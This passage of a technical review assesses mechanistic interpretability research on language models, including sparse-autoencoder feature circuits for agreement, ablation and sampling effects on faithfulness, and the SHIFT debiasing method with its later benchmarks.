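These ratios of 15 and 100 overstate the features' advantage, because the feature circuits include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage. Removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the maximum faithfulness a circuit of any size could reach.

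The quality of the SAEs probably explains the difference. In Pythia, replacing one attention output with its SAE reconstruction raises the prediction loss by at most 0.05, and replacing one MLP output raises it by at most 0.15. Replacing the residual stream after a layer raises it by 0.24 to 0.58. Later layers also get all their input from the residual stream, so they can't recover what its SAE misses from anywhere else. Part of the main result therefore depends on vectors that nobody can interpret.

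The completeness results are more favourable. Ablating only a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the models' performance on the task, even when every error node stayed in place. With neuron circuits, this required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. So the error nodes cannot produce agreement without the selected features, although the features also need the error nodes to produce it fully. However, breaking a behaviour is easier than reproducing it, because removing any one necessary part is enough, as the product f₁ · f₂ illustrates. The experiment therefore does not show that the few ablated nodes produce most of the behaviour.

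### What the relative-clause circuits show

Marks and colleagues labelled the nodes of the two small relative-clause circuits by hand, 86 in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. They interpreted both circuits as having the same two pathways.

The phrase "The girl that the teacher sees" should continue with "has". In the first pathway, features at "girl" detect a singular noun and promote verb forms that match it, wherever the verb comes. The second pathway begins with the same features. Other features then detect that a relative clause has started, and attention carries the subject's number forward to the clause's last word, "sees", where the model predicts the verb. Features there promote "has" over "have".

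Gemma has an additional group of features, which the researchers call noun-phrase number trackers. They represent whether a phrase's main noun is singular or plural, and stay active until the phrase ends. They promote the matching verb form at every position, most strongly at the last word.

In each model, the circuits for prepositional phrases share more than 85 percent of their features with the relative-clause circuits, including many that detect the start of both kinds of phrase. Simple agreement and agreement within a relative clause need only noun-number features in early layers and verb-number features in later ones.

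However, both relative-clause circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21. Suppose the full model gives the right verb a log probability 3 units higher than the wrong verb, odds of about 20 to 1, and the fully ablated model gives both verbs the same probability. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.21 would reduce the difference to 0.63 units, or odds of less than 2 to 1.

This score is also surprisingly low for Pythia, since about 100 nodes usually explained most of its performance. That result is an average over four structures, some of them easier. The two node counts may also cover different parts of the model, because many of the 86 nodes are in the early layers that the main test leaves out.

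The remaining four fifths could come from more features of the same kinds, each too weak to pass the threshold, in which case the description would be correct but incomplete. They could also come from a mechanism that the small circuit lacks. The first explanation is more likely because Marks and colleagues chose their thresholds to display the full range of feature types, but the score is consistent with both. The overlap with the prepositional-phrase circuits is better evidence, because those circuits came from different sentences. A direct test would be to ablate only the features that detect clause boundaries and check whether the model then loses the subject's number at the end of the clause.

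The labels also add some uncertainty. The researchers could not interpret the error nodes, so they grouped them by their position or their neighbours. In the readability study, people describing features often named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked the grammatical patterns that matter here, such as plural nouns.

### The same tests with a different kind of neuron

The neurons in this comparison were outputs of the MLP, attention and residual stream. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement tests on the hidden units inside each MLP of Llama-3.1-8B. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which encourages computations to line up with individual hidden units but not with individual output coordinates.

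The attribution scores fit this explanation. The hidden units' scores varied more and had more outliers than the other neurons' scores, so fewer units were needed to reach the same total effect. The highest-scoring units were spread fairly evenly across the layers, while the highest-scoring coordinates of the MLP output were concentrated in the last two layers.

Integrated gradients with ten steps gave circuits of hidden units that were about a hundred times smaller than those of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than those of SAE features. The difference between hidden units and SAE features disappeared when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP. With RelP, about 200 hidden units had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also helped slightly with SAEs trained on MLP outputs, but not with SAEs trained on the residual stream. Hidden units also gave sparser circuits than MLP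 outputs in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with 65,000 features gave circuits about as sparse as those with 16,000.

This result does not fully replace the original experiment, because Arora and colleagues appear to have tested one kind of activation at a time. A circuit of MLP units leaves attention running as usual, and attention carries the subject's number from the noun to the verb. Marks and colleagues' circuits had to include features for that step too. The fairest comparison is therefore between hidden units and SAE features of the MLP output, which are about equal.

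Arora and colleagues also selected circuits of hidden units by their edges. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring units, they removed weak edges and dropped any unit left without inputs or without outputs. Direct effects, calculated with a stop gradient on the layers in between, worked better than total effects, but it took about 100,000 edges to pass 80 percent faithfulness. Their formula for running a circuit ablates only nodes, so the experiment seems to test the units that the surviving edges keep, not the effect of cutting a single edge.

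The neuron results support the remaining argument for SAE features, which is that they are easier to interpret. For sentences with prepositional phrases, the highest-scoring neuron is strongly positive on the English word "it" and strongly negative on some Russian nouns and pronouns, including those for "who" and "person". Arora and colleagues interpret it as a neuron for singular nouns and third-person pronouns in particular languages. That is plausible, but the neuron needs more interpretation than a feature that is active throughout plural noun phrases. Because neuron activations can be negative, each neuron also needs two descriptions, one for each sign.

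Their second case study is more encouraging for neurons. The researchers asked the chat version of the same Llama model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model should infer Texas and then answer Austin. They picked 23 units with meaningful descriptions from the circuit's 257 and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer as expected. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Rescaling the sixth group, "state", did not change the top answer. In most cases on a set of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" unit made the model name the state instead of its capital.

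Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They also removed 12 units by hand because these were active on every dataset. SAE circuits need similar cleaning. Marks and colleagues did not annotate the Gemma features that are active mainly on the start-of-text marker, because these can have large effects but nobody could interpret them.

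### Features and circuits on a common benchmark

Agreement is a narrow test, and researchers have tended to evaluate their methods with their own measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with fixed inputs for four tasks: identifying an indirect object, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. One part tests features, and the other tests circuits of attention heads and MLPs. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

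The feature test starts from a hypothesis about a variable inside the model, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The researcher selects features that should represent this variable, then runs the model on one input with those features set to their values from a second input. If the correct answer is option D in the first question and option B in the second, changing the right features should make the model answer B. This test is stricter than checking that the output changes, because it specifies what the new output should be.

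SAE features did no better than neurons here. The best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses examples of the chosen variable to learn directions for it. Part of its advantage over SAEs comes from this supervision, since SAEs learn their features without information about which variables matter. The main attraction of SAEs is that researchers can therefore use them without guessing the mechanism in advance. But neurons require no supervision either, so the lack of it doesn't explain why SAE features failed to beat them.

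*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the benchmark's later competition, in which entries that used nonlinear functions to extract the variable improved substantially on earlier results. This may mean that some variables do not lie along fixed directions of the kind an SAE is trained to find. A flexible function trained on the variable may also compute part of the variable itself, which would make the function's success weaker evidence about the model.

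For circuits, Mueller and colleagues separate two aims that are often combined in a single faithfulness score: finding the components that help the model perform well, and finding every component with a strong effect, including those that hurt performance. They plot faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them. For the first aim, they use the circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is the area under this curve, so higher is better. For the second, they use the circuit-model distance (CMD), which is the area between the curve and the line at 1, so 0 is best. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 outperforms the model it is supposed to explain, which improves CPR but worsens CMD.

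Arora and colleagues report the distances for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over five sets of questions:

| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients for nodes | 0.41 |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients for edges, interpolating the inputs | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients for edges, interpolating the activations | 0.16 |
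| RelP for edges | 0.08 |

Marks and colleagues interpolate activations when attributing behaviour to features. For edges between large components, this approach did worse than ordinary attribution patching, mostly because of the science questions. Integrated gradients clearly helped with the early layers of Pythia, but that is little reason to expect a benefit for every model and task.

However, the distance reflects almost nothing about how faithful very small circuits are. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0 up to 1 percent of the edges and 1 from 2 percent onwards, its distance would be about 0.014, because the sizes at which it fails cover such a small part of the axis. The left end of the curve is therefore a better guide than the total area for anyone who wants a graph small enough to read.

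### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Faithfulness scores depend on what replaces the ablated nodes, although in a simple linear model the choice would often make no difference. Suppose the circuit contributes 2.8 to the metric and the rest of the model contributes 1.2, and both contributions change sign on the patch input. Mean ablation sets the rest's contribution to 0, so the faithfulness is 2.8/4 = 0.7. With patch values instead, m(C) = 2.8 − 1.2 = 1.6 and m(∅) = −4, so the faithfulness is again (1.6 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.7.

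In a nonlinear model, mean ablation and zero ablation can give very different faithfulness scores. Suppose the metric is k · n, where n represents the subject's number and is 4 on the input, and k is a feature with activation 1 on every sentence in the dataset. If a circuit contains only n, mean ablation leaves k at 1 and the faithfulness is 1, but zero ablation sets k to 0 and the faithfulness drops to 0. Both scores are correct, because mean ablation tests whether the circuit contains the nodes that distinguish one sentence in the dataset from another, while zero ablation tests whether it contains everything the output requires.

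Changing the patch input can even change the task. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with the indirect-object sentences about John and Mary. If the patch input replaces a name with a random one, the question becomes why the model prefers the correct name to a random one, rather than how it produces the correct name. They therefore fix the patch input for each example in the benchmark.

The choice of replacement activations also affects the scores used to select a circuit. On the same Llama tests, attribution patching of edges had an average distance of 0.08 when it estimated the effect of switching to patch activations and 0.15 when it used average activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) cites three earlier papers for the general problem: *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, *Finding Transformer Circuits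 with Edge Pruning* and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

Comparisons between methods may depend less on the choice of ablation than the scores themselves do. When Arora and colleagues tested circuits found from single inputs, hidden MLP units gave the smallest circuits and RelP outperformed integrated gradients under both mean and zero ablation. Researchers can check under several ablations whether one method finds smaller circuits than another, but they need to report the ablation used when they claim that a circuit explains 70 percent of a behaviour.

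### Whether another sample gives the same circuit

Even with the ablation fixed, a circuit depends on the inputs used to find it. Méloux and colleagues treat a node's or edge's average effect as a statistical estimate whose error researchers seldom report. They examined three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each task, they used the bootstrap, sampling with replacement from the original dataset to make 100 new ones, and reran the whole procedure on each. They also paraphrased the prompts, changed the patch inputs, and varied settings such as whether to use a mean or a median.

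They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 60 have an index of 60/140 = 0.43, although each contains 60 percent of the other's edges.

The effects varied a great deal between inputs, even when measured exactly. Attribution patching and EAP-IG, the version of integrated gradients that interpolates the inputs, added more noise. Selecting a circuit then amplified the differences, and the circuits were unstable under nearly every kind of change. Varying several settings at once produced many different circuits for the same GPT-2 task, completing a year with a later one. No method was consistently more stable than the others.

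A threshold can magnify small errors even when the estimates look precise. Suppose a feature's effect has a true average of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.3 across inputs. With 300 pairs, the standard error of the average is 0.3/√300 = 0.017. If the node threshold is 0.1, the feature will fall below it in more than a quarter of samples. A circuit with many features near the threshold will therefore differ from sample to sample, although its most important nodes may hardly change.

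Two different circuits can also be equally good. With the metric min(f₁ + f₂, 1), either feature alone has a faithfulness of 1, so small errors determine which one a researcher reports. Two circuits with low overlap may both be right, so neither should be presented as the only mechanism. Méloux and colleagues recommend routine bootstrapping and stability scores for this reason. They studied edges between heads and MLPs, and it would be useful to make the same measurements for sparse features. SAEs often split one property over several features, which gives a selection method more near-equivalent choices and might make feature circuits even less stable.

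Some of the variation comes from the model rather than the method. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, then ranked the edges of Gemma-2-2B by importance for each type and compared the rankings. Linking types whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 gave roughly five groups. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from problems with a longer second number, although order doesn't affect the sum. In some cases, swapping the lengths also changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percent.

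A single circuit for "addition" would average over these groups and might describe none of them well. At a correlation of 0.4, all 64 types belonged to one group, so they do share some components. Researchers should check whether scores differ systematically between kinds of input before treating the spread as noise.

### Causes that an average hides

With sparse features, causes can also go missing through feature absorption, independently of sampling. Chanin and colleagues described this effect in 2024, in which a specific feature takes over part of what a general feature represents. For example, an SAE might have one feature for words that start with "E" and another for elephants. One would expect both to be active on "Elephant", but the SAE can use one fewer active feature by building the first letter into the elephant feature and leaving the general one at zero.

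The training penalty encourages merging the two directions into one feature. Suppose the directions are perpendicular and each needs an activation of 1. With separate features, the activations sum to 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them produces the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so a penalty on the sum of activations favours merging. A penalty on the number of active features favours it even more, because merging reduces the count from 2 to 1.

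For a circuit about first letters, the elephant feature is then the real cause on only one word. Its average effect over the dataset is tiny, so it falls below the threshold and is left out. The circuit keeps the general "E" feature, whose label seems to cover every case, and the diagram doesn't show the exceptions.

An experiment on Gemma 2B gives some idea of how common such omissions could be. The prompts listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a word beginning with "E", such as "Elephant", so the correct continuation was always "E". The metric was the logit of "E" minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. Across 5,000 prompts, two features in the residual stream after layer 5 had average scores about ten times larger than those of any other feature. A small circuit would keep these two, but on about 20 percent of the prompts the highest-scoring feature was neither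 of them.

Absorption does not seem to explain most of the missing features, judging by their directions. In the idealised example, the merged elephant feature has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the "E" direction because it contains that direction. In the experiment, only 6 percent of the missing features had a similarity above 0.025 with either of the two main features, compared with nearly a quarter of all features in the SAE. Most of the missing features therefore seem to promote "E" by a separate route. They might be backups that act when the main features are inactive, but the experiment did not test this, and it covered only one letter and one layer.

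The usual faithfulness score is an average over inputs, so it can hide the inputs on which a circuit fails. A circuit that works perfectly on 80 percent of inputs and fails completely on the rest can score 0.8, the same as one that recovers 80 percent of the metric on every input. The first circuit is missing a mechanism, while the second may only be missing some weak nodes. Reporting the score for each input would distinguish them, and attribution on the inputs that fail would show which features to add.

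## Editing a model through its selected features

A circuit can also show which features to remove. A classifier may give the right answers for the wrong reasons, for example by recognising nurses from the word "she". The usual remedies need labelled examples in which the intended signal and the unintended one come apart. Marks and colleagues wanted a method for cases where nobody has such examples. In their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a person reads the features the classifier relies on and deletes those that have nothing to do with the task. It has four steps:

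1. Compute a circuit for the classifier's accuracy. The metric is −log C(y|x), where C(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y. There are no matched inputs, so each feature gets the single-input score, which estimates the effect of setting it to zero.
2. Have a person look at each feature in the circuit and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
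4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original data with those features still switched off.

The last step is to retrain the classifier, because it learned its weights while the deleted features were present, and those weights may work badly without them. Retraining also tests the deletion, since the classifier can relearn the unintended signal if that signal still predicts the training labels and some trace of it survives in the activations.

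### Professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies with labels for profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

The classifier averages the residual stream over all tokens of a biography at one layer and applies logistic regression. For Pythia-70M, the researchers picked the layer that did best on biographies like those in the training set. In Gemma-2-2B many layers did equally well, so they used the balanced test set for this one choice and picked layer 22, where the classifier generalised worst. This choice leaves the most room for improvement, but it also makes the Gemma classifier more biased than a typical one would be.

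The circuit had 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. The researchers looked up each feature on Neuronpedia, a website that shows the texts on which a feature is most active and the tokens it promotes. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant and deleted them. One of the deleted features is active on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes "husband" and "née". They kept a feature for words such as "RN" and "nurse".

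The experiment compared SHIFT with several alternatives. Random ablation deletes as many features as SHIFT does, but chooses them at random. Concept bottleneck probing (CBP) gives the classifier only the similarity between a biography's representation and those of 20 chosen keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". Two "skylines" choose what to ablate using the balanced set's labels, which are unavailable to SHIFT. The feature skyline ablates the 55 or 43 features in the circuit that contribute most to predicting gender, and the neuron skyline ablates the same number of neurons. The oracle is a classifier trained directly on the balanced set.

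All figures below are percentages on the balanced set. Gender accuracy measures how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, with "professor" counting as male and "nurse" as female, so 50 is ideal. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
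|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random ablation | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| CBP | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
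| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

An early version of the paper gave the same figures for Pythia, without the random ablation, and had no results for Gemma.

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matches the oracle in both models. In Gemma, deleting the features without retraining left a classifier much worse than CBP. Marks and colleagues claim on their project page that SHIFT performs as well as training on balanced data, but this is true only after retraining.

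We can work out from the profession and gender accuracies which groups SHIFT made the classifier worse on. For a male professor or a female nurse, an answer that is right about profession also matches gender. For a male nurse or a female professor, an answer matches only one of the two. With four groups of equal size, the average accuracy on male professors and female nurses is the sum of the profession and gender accuracies minus one half. For the original Gemma classifier this is 0.677 + 0.819 − 0.5, or 99.6 percent. SHIFT lowered it to 77.5 percent and raised the average for male nurses and female professors from about 36 to 74.5 percent. So deleting the features removed the dependence on gender but also made the classifier worse on the groups it used to get right. Retraining restored accuracy on those groups and left gender accuracy at 52.4 percent, so the remaining activations can't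 have contained much usable information about gender.

### What the person contributes

SHIFT depends on features that a person can interpret. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. In their interpretability study, the thirty features with the largest estimated effects on the biography task averaged 81.5 out of 100, versus 36.0 for the corresponding neurons.

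The neuron skyline needs no interpretation but still did far worse than SHIFT, so readability was not the only problem with neurons. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in predicting gender also help to predict profession. That fits the results for Pythia, where ablation lowered gender accuracy only to 73.2 percent. In Gemma, gender accuracy rose slightly, and 43 neurons may be too few to remove a signal spread over thousands.

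Marks and colleagues compare SHIFT with the feature skyline to test the person's choices, and conclude that SHIFT identifies the best features to remove, or nearly so. In Pythia, SHIFT had higher worst-group accuracy than the skyline, which is possible because the skyline ranks features by their individual effects without accounting for how they combine.

But the skyline's features come from the same circuit, so they could hardly have differed much from the person's. Any two selections of 55 features from 67 have at least 43 in common. In Gemma, two selections of 43 from 46 can differ in at most three features. Most of the selection had already happened in the first step, when attribution reduced hundreds of thousands of features to a few dozen that were mostly about gender. Ablating random features from outside the circuit had almost no effect, which confirms that this step matters. A better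 test of the person's judgement would be to delete the whole circuit, or a random 55 of its 67 features, but Marks and colleagues report neither.

The person decides which few features to keep, which can be difficult. A feature for words about nursing is clearly relevant, but one for words about caring for patients might be relevant or might mostly track how people write about women. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators and with the task.

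The researchers also knew in advance that gender was the unintended signal, because they had built the training set to make it so. SHIFT is supposed to work without this knowledge. Gender is easy to notice in a list of features about pronouns and first names, but a subtler signal might not be. A convincing experiment would be to give the circuit to someone who doesn't know what the unintended signal is.

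### Replacing the person with a program

Because SHIFT ends in a measurable improvement, researchers have turned it into a test of SAEs. If an SAE has separate features for gender and profession, deleting the first should leave the second intact. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the procedure and scored each SAE by

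S = (A_ablated − A_original) / (A_oracle − A_original)

where each A is an accuracy on the intended label. The score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves without retraining. By this measure, the original experiment scores (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 in Pythia and 0.30 in Gemma.

To pick the features, they multiplied the dot product of each feature's direction and the classifier's weights by the difference between the feature's average activations on the two classes. This is attribution patching, but the gradient needs no approximation because a linear classifier reads the SAE's output directly. In place of a person, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated how closely each feature was related to each concept, based on five texts and five promoted tokens per feature. After the researchers adjusted the instructions using 60 examples they had labelled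 themselves, the model's ratings agreed moderately with theirs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the judge made little difference to how SAEs compared. A simpler variant drops the judge and selects features with a second classifier trained to predict gender. This is fast, but it needs gender labels, so it no longer tests whether anyone could discover the unintended signal.

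Karvonen and colleagues also repeated the professor-and-nurse experiment in Pythia-70M with different SAEs:

| SAEs with features ablated | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Standard SAEs, embeddings and layers 0–4 | 88% |
| Standard SAE, embeddings only | 86% |
| Standard SAEs, layers 0–4 | 84% |
| One TopK SAE, residual stream after layer 4 | 90% |

A single TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of features active per token, did slightly better than the 16 standard SAEs of the original set-up. More surprisingly, ablating features in the embeddings alone gave nearly the whole improvement. An embedding depends only on the token itself, so this ablation just changes how the model represents individual words. Many nodes in the original circuit also just detect gendered pronouns and names. Neutralising those words in the text would probably have worked almost as well, so these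 biographies are an easy test for a method that can edit features in every layer.

### Other datasets and other SAEs

For architects and journalists, the best SAE also raised Pythia's profession accuracy, from 63 to 88 percent. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the classifiers relied mainly on profession even though gender predicted the labels equally well. Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the experiment and deleted profession features to improve gender accuracy, which rose from 64 to 83 percent for professors and nurses and from 69 to 94 percent for architects and journalists. Whether classifiers relied more on gender or profession depended on the model and on training settings such as the batch size. The method also worked in Gemma on Amazon reviews, where the two signals were product type and whether the review was favourable. The improved accuracies all come from the best of many SAEs,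 so a researcher with only one SAE should expect lower accuracy.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned the variant without a judge into a standard benchmark called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). They applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven types, using four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories, and usually ablated 20 features. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size to learn broad and specific features together, did best in Gemma-2-2B. Their advantage disappeared in Pythia-160M, and the researchers attribute this to the smaller model's weaker grasp of the concepts.

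Most types of SAE became worse for editing as their dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, even though larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately. Ablating more features did not generally remove this disadvantage. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split a concept such as gender into many specific features, so that ablating the top few leaves the rest in place.

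Other researchers have since used the test to compare training methods. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports consistently higher SCR scores for its method in Pythia-160M, but standard training scored slightly higher for the sparsest SAEs in Gemma-2-2B. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that naive bagging, a simple way of combining several SAEs, performed poorly.

Such comparisons may not mean much. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), by one of the researchers behind SAEBench, audits SCR and recommends against using it to evaluate SAEs. For two of four SAEs, the SCR score fell as training went on, even with only 10 features ablated. Scores from the earlier automated version mostly rose during training, so the result seems to depend on the set-up.

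The most damaging evidence comes from artificial activations, which Chanin built from known features to measure how well each SAE had recovered them. With 10 features ablated, the correlation between SCR and the match to the true features was +0.65, but a perfect dictionary still scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The correlation fell to −0.31 with 50 features and −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores. SAEBench usually ablates 20 features, which is between the first two settings. The scores probably fall because a good dictionary needs only a few features for the unwanted concept, so ablating a fixed number also removes useful ones. A person using SHIFT can stop once the irrelevant features are gone.

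Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), a related test from the 2024 study, did no better. It ablates the features for one class, such as dentists, and checks whether accuracy falls more for that class than for others. With 10 features ablated, TPP scores had a correlation of −0.03 with how well the features matched the true ones.

These failures concern the ranking of SAEs and don't undo the improvement that Marks and colleagues measured in two classifiers, but they make it harder to predict how well SHIFT will work elsewhere. For one standard 65,000-feature SAE in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin found an average SCR score of 0.17 with 10 features ablated and 0.35 with 500. Deletion alone therefore closed about a third of the gap at best, close to the 0.30 from the original Gemma experiment. Retraining closed the rest of the gap in that experiment, but SCR omits this step, and none of these later tests repeated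 it.

### Finding behaviours automatically

In SHIFT and the agreement tests, the researchers chose the behaviour first. Marks and colleagues also built a pipeline that finds behaviours by itself in the Pile, a large collection of text, using Pythia-70M:

1. Collect contexts in which the model confidently predicts the correct next token, with a probability above about 90 or 74 percent depending on the experiment.
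2. Discard those in which the last token of the context and the correct next token already appeared together earlier. Otherwise simple repetition would dominate.
3. Describe each remaining context by a vector that reflects what the model does on it.
4. Group contexts with similar vectors into clusters.
5. Compute a circuit for each cluster from single-input scores, with −log P(correct token) as the metric.

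For the third step, the researchers tried activations of the model or of SAE features, estimated effects on the prediction, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. Using the gradient follows earlier work by Michaud and colleagues. With 8,192 contexts, comparing every pair was practical. For parameter gradients, they used 100,000 contexts, compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers by random projection, and applied k-means, a faster clustering algorithm. The pipeline produced thousands of clusters, each with a circuit.

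In cluster 382, the model continues numbered sequences. After "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter", for example, it predicts "4". The second step keeps contexts like this because "Chapter 4" has not occurred yet. The circuit contains two kinds of feature. General succession features in the attention output of layer 3 promote the next item for many numbers and letters. Narrow induction features respond to a repeated pattern with one particular number in it. When a word that came before "3" appears again, such a feature promotes "3", "III" or "4". The two kinds combine in layer 5, where the most active feature turns "3" into "4" specifically in lists whose items all begin with the same text.

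Another cluster, in which the model predicts "to" before a verb, also mixes two mechanisms. One set of features responds to words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to". Another responds to the object in phrases like "They asked us to". Both promote "to" in the last layer, mostly by separate routes. A cluster can therefore contain similar predictions that the model makes in different ways. Averaging over the cluster may hide a rare cause, such as an induction feature for a number that seldom appears.

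Marks and colleagues call the evaluation of these clusters and circuits "an important open problem". They labelled the features of a few circuits by hand and published the rest without labels. They report no faithfulness scores for any of the circuits, and no measure of which kind of vector gives the best clusters. The pipeline deliberately leaves out everything the model gets wrong or is unsure about, which is where someone looking for unexpected faults would look. The account of the number cluster is based on estimated effects and on reading the features, but it could easily be tested by ablating the succession features after "Chapter 3 … Chapter". If the account is right, the model should become less likely to continue with "4" and might repeat "3" instead.
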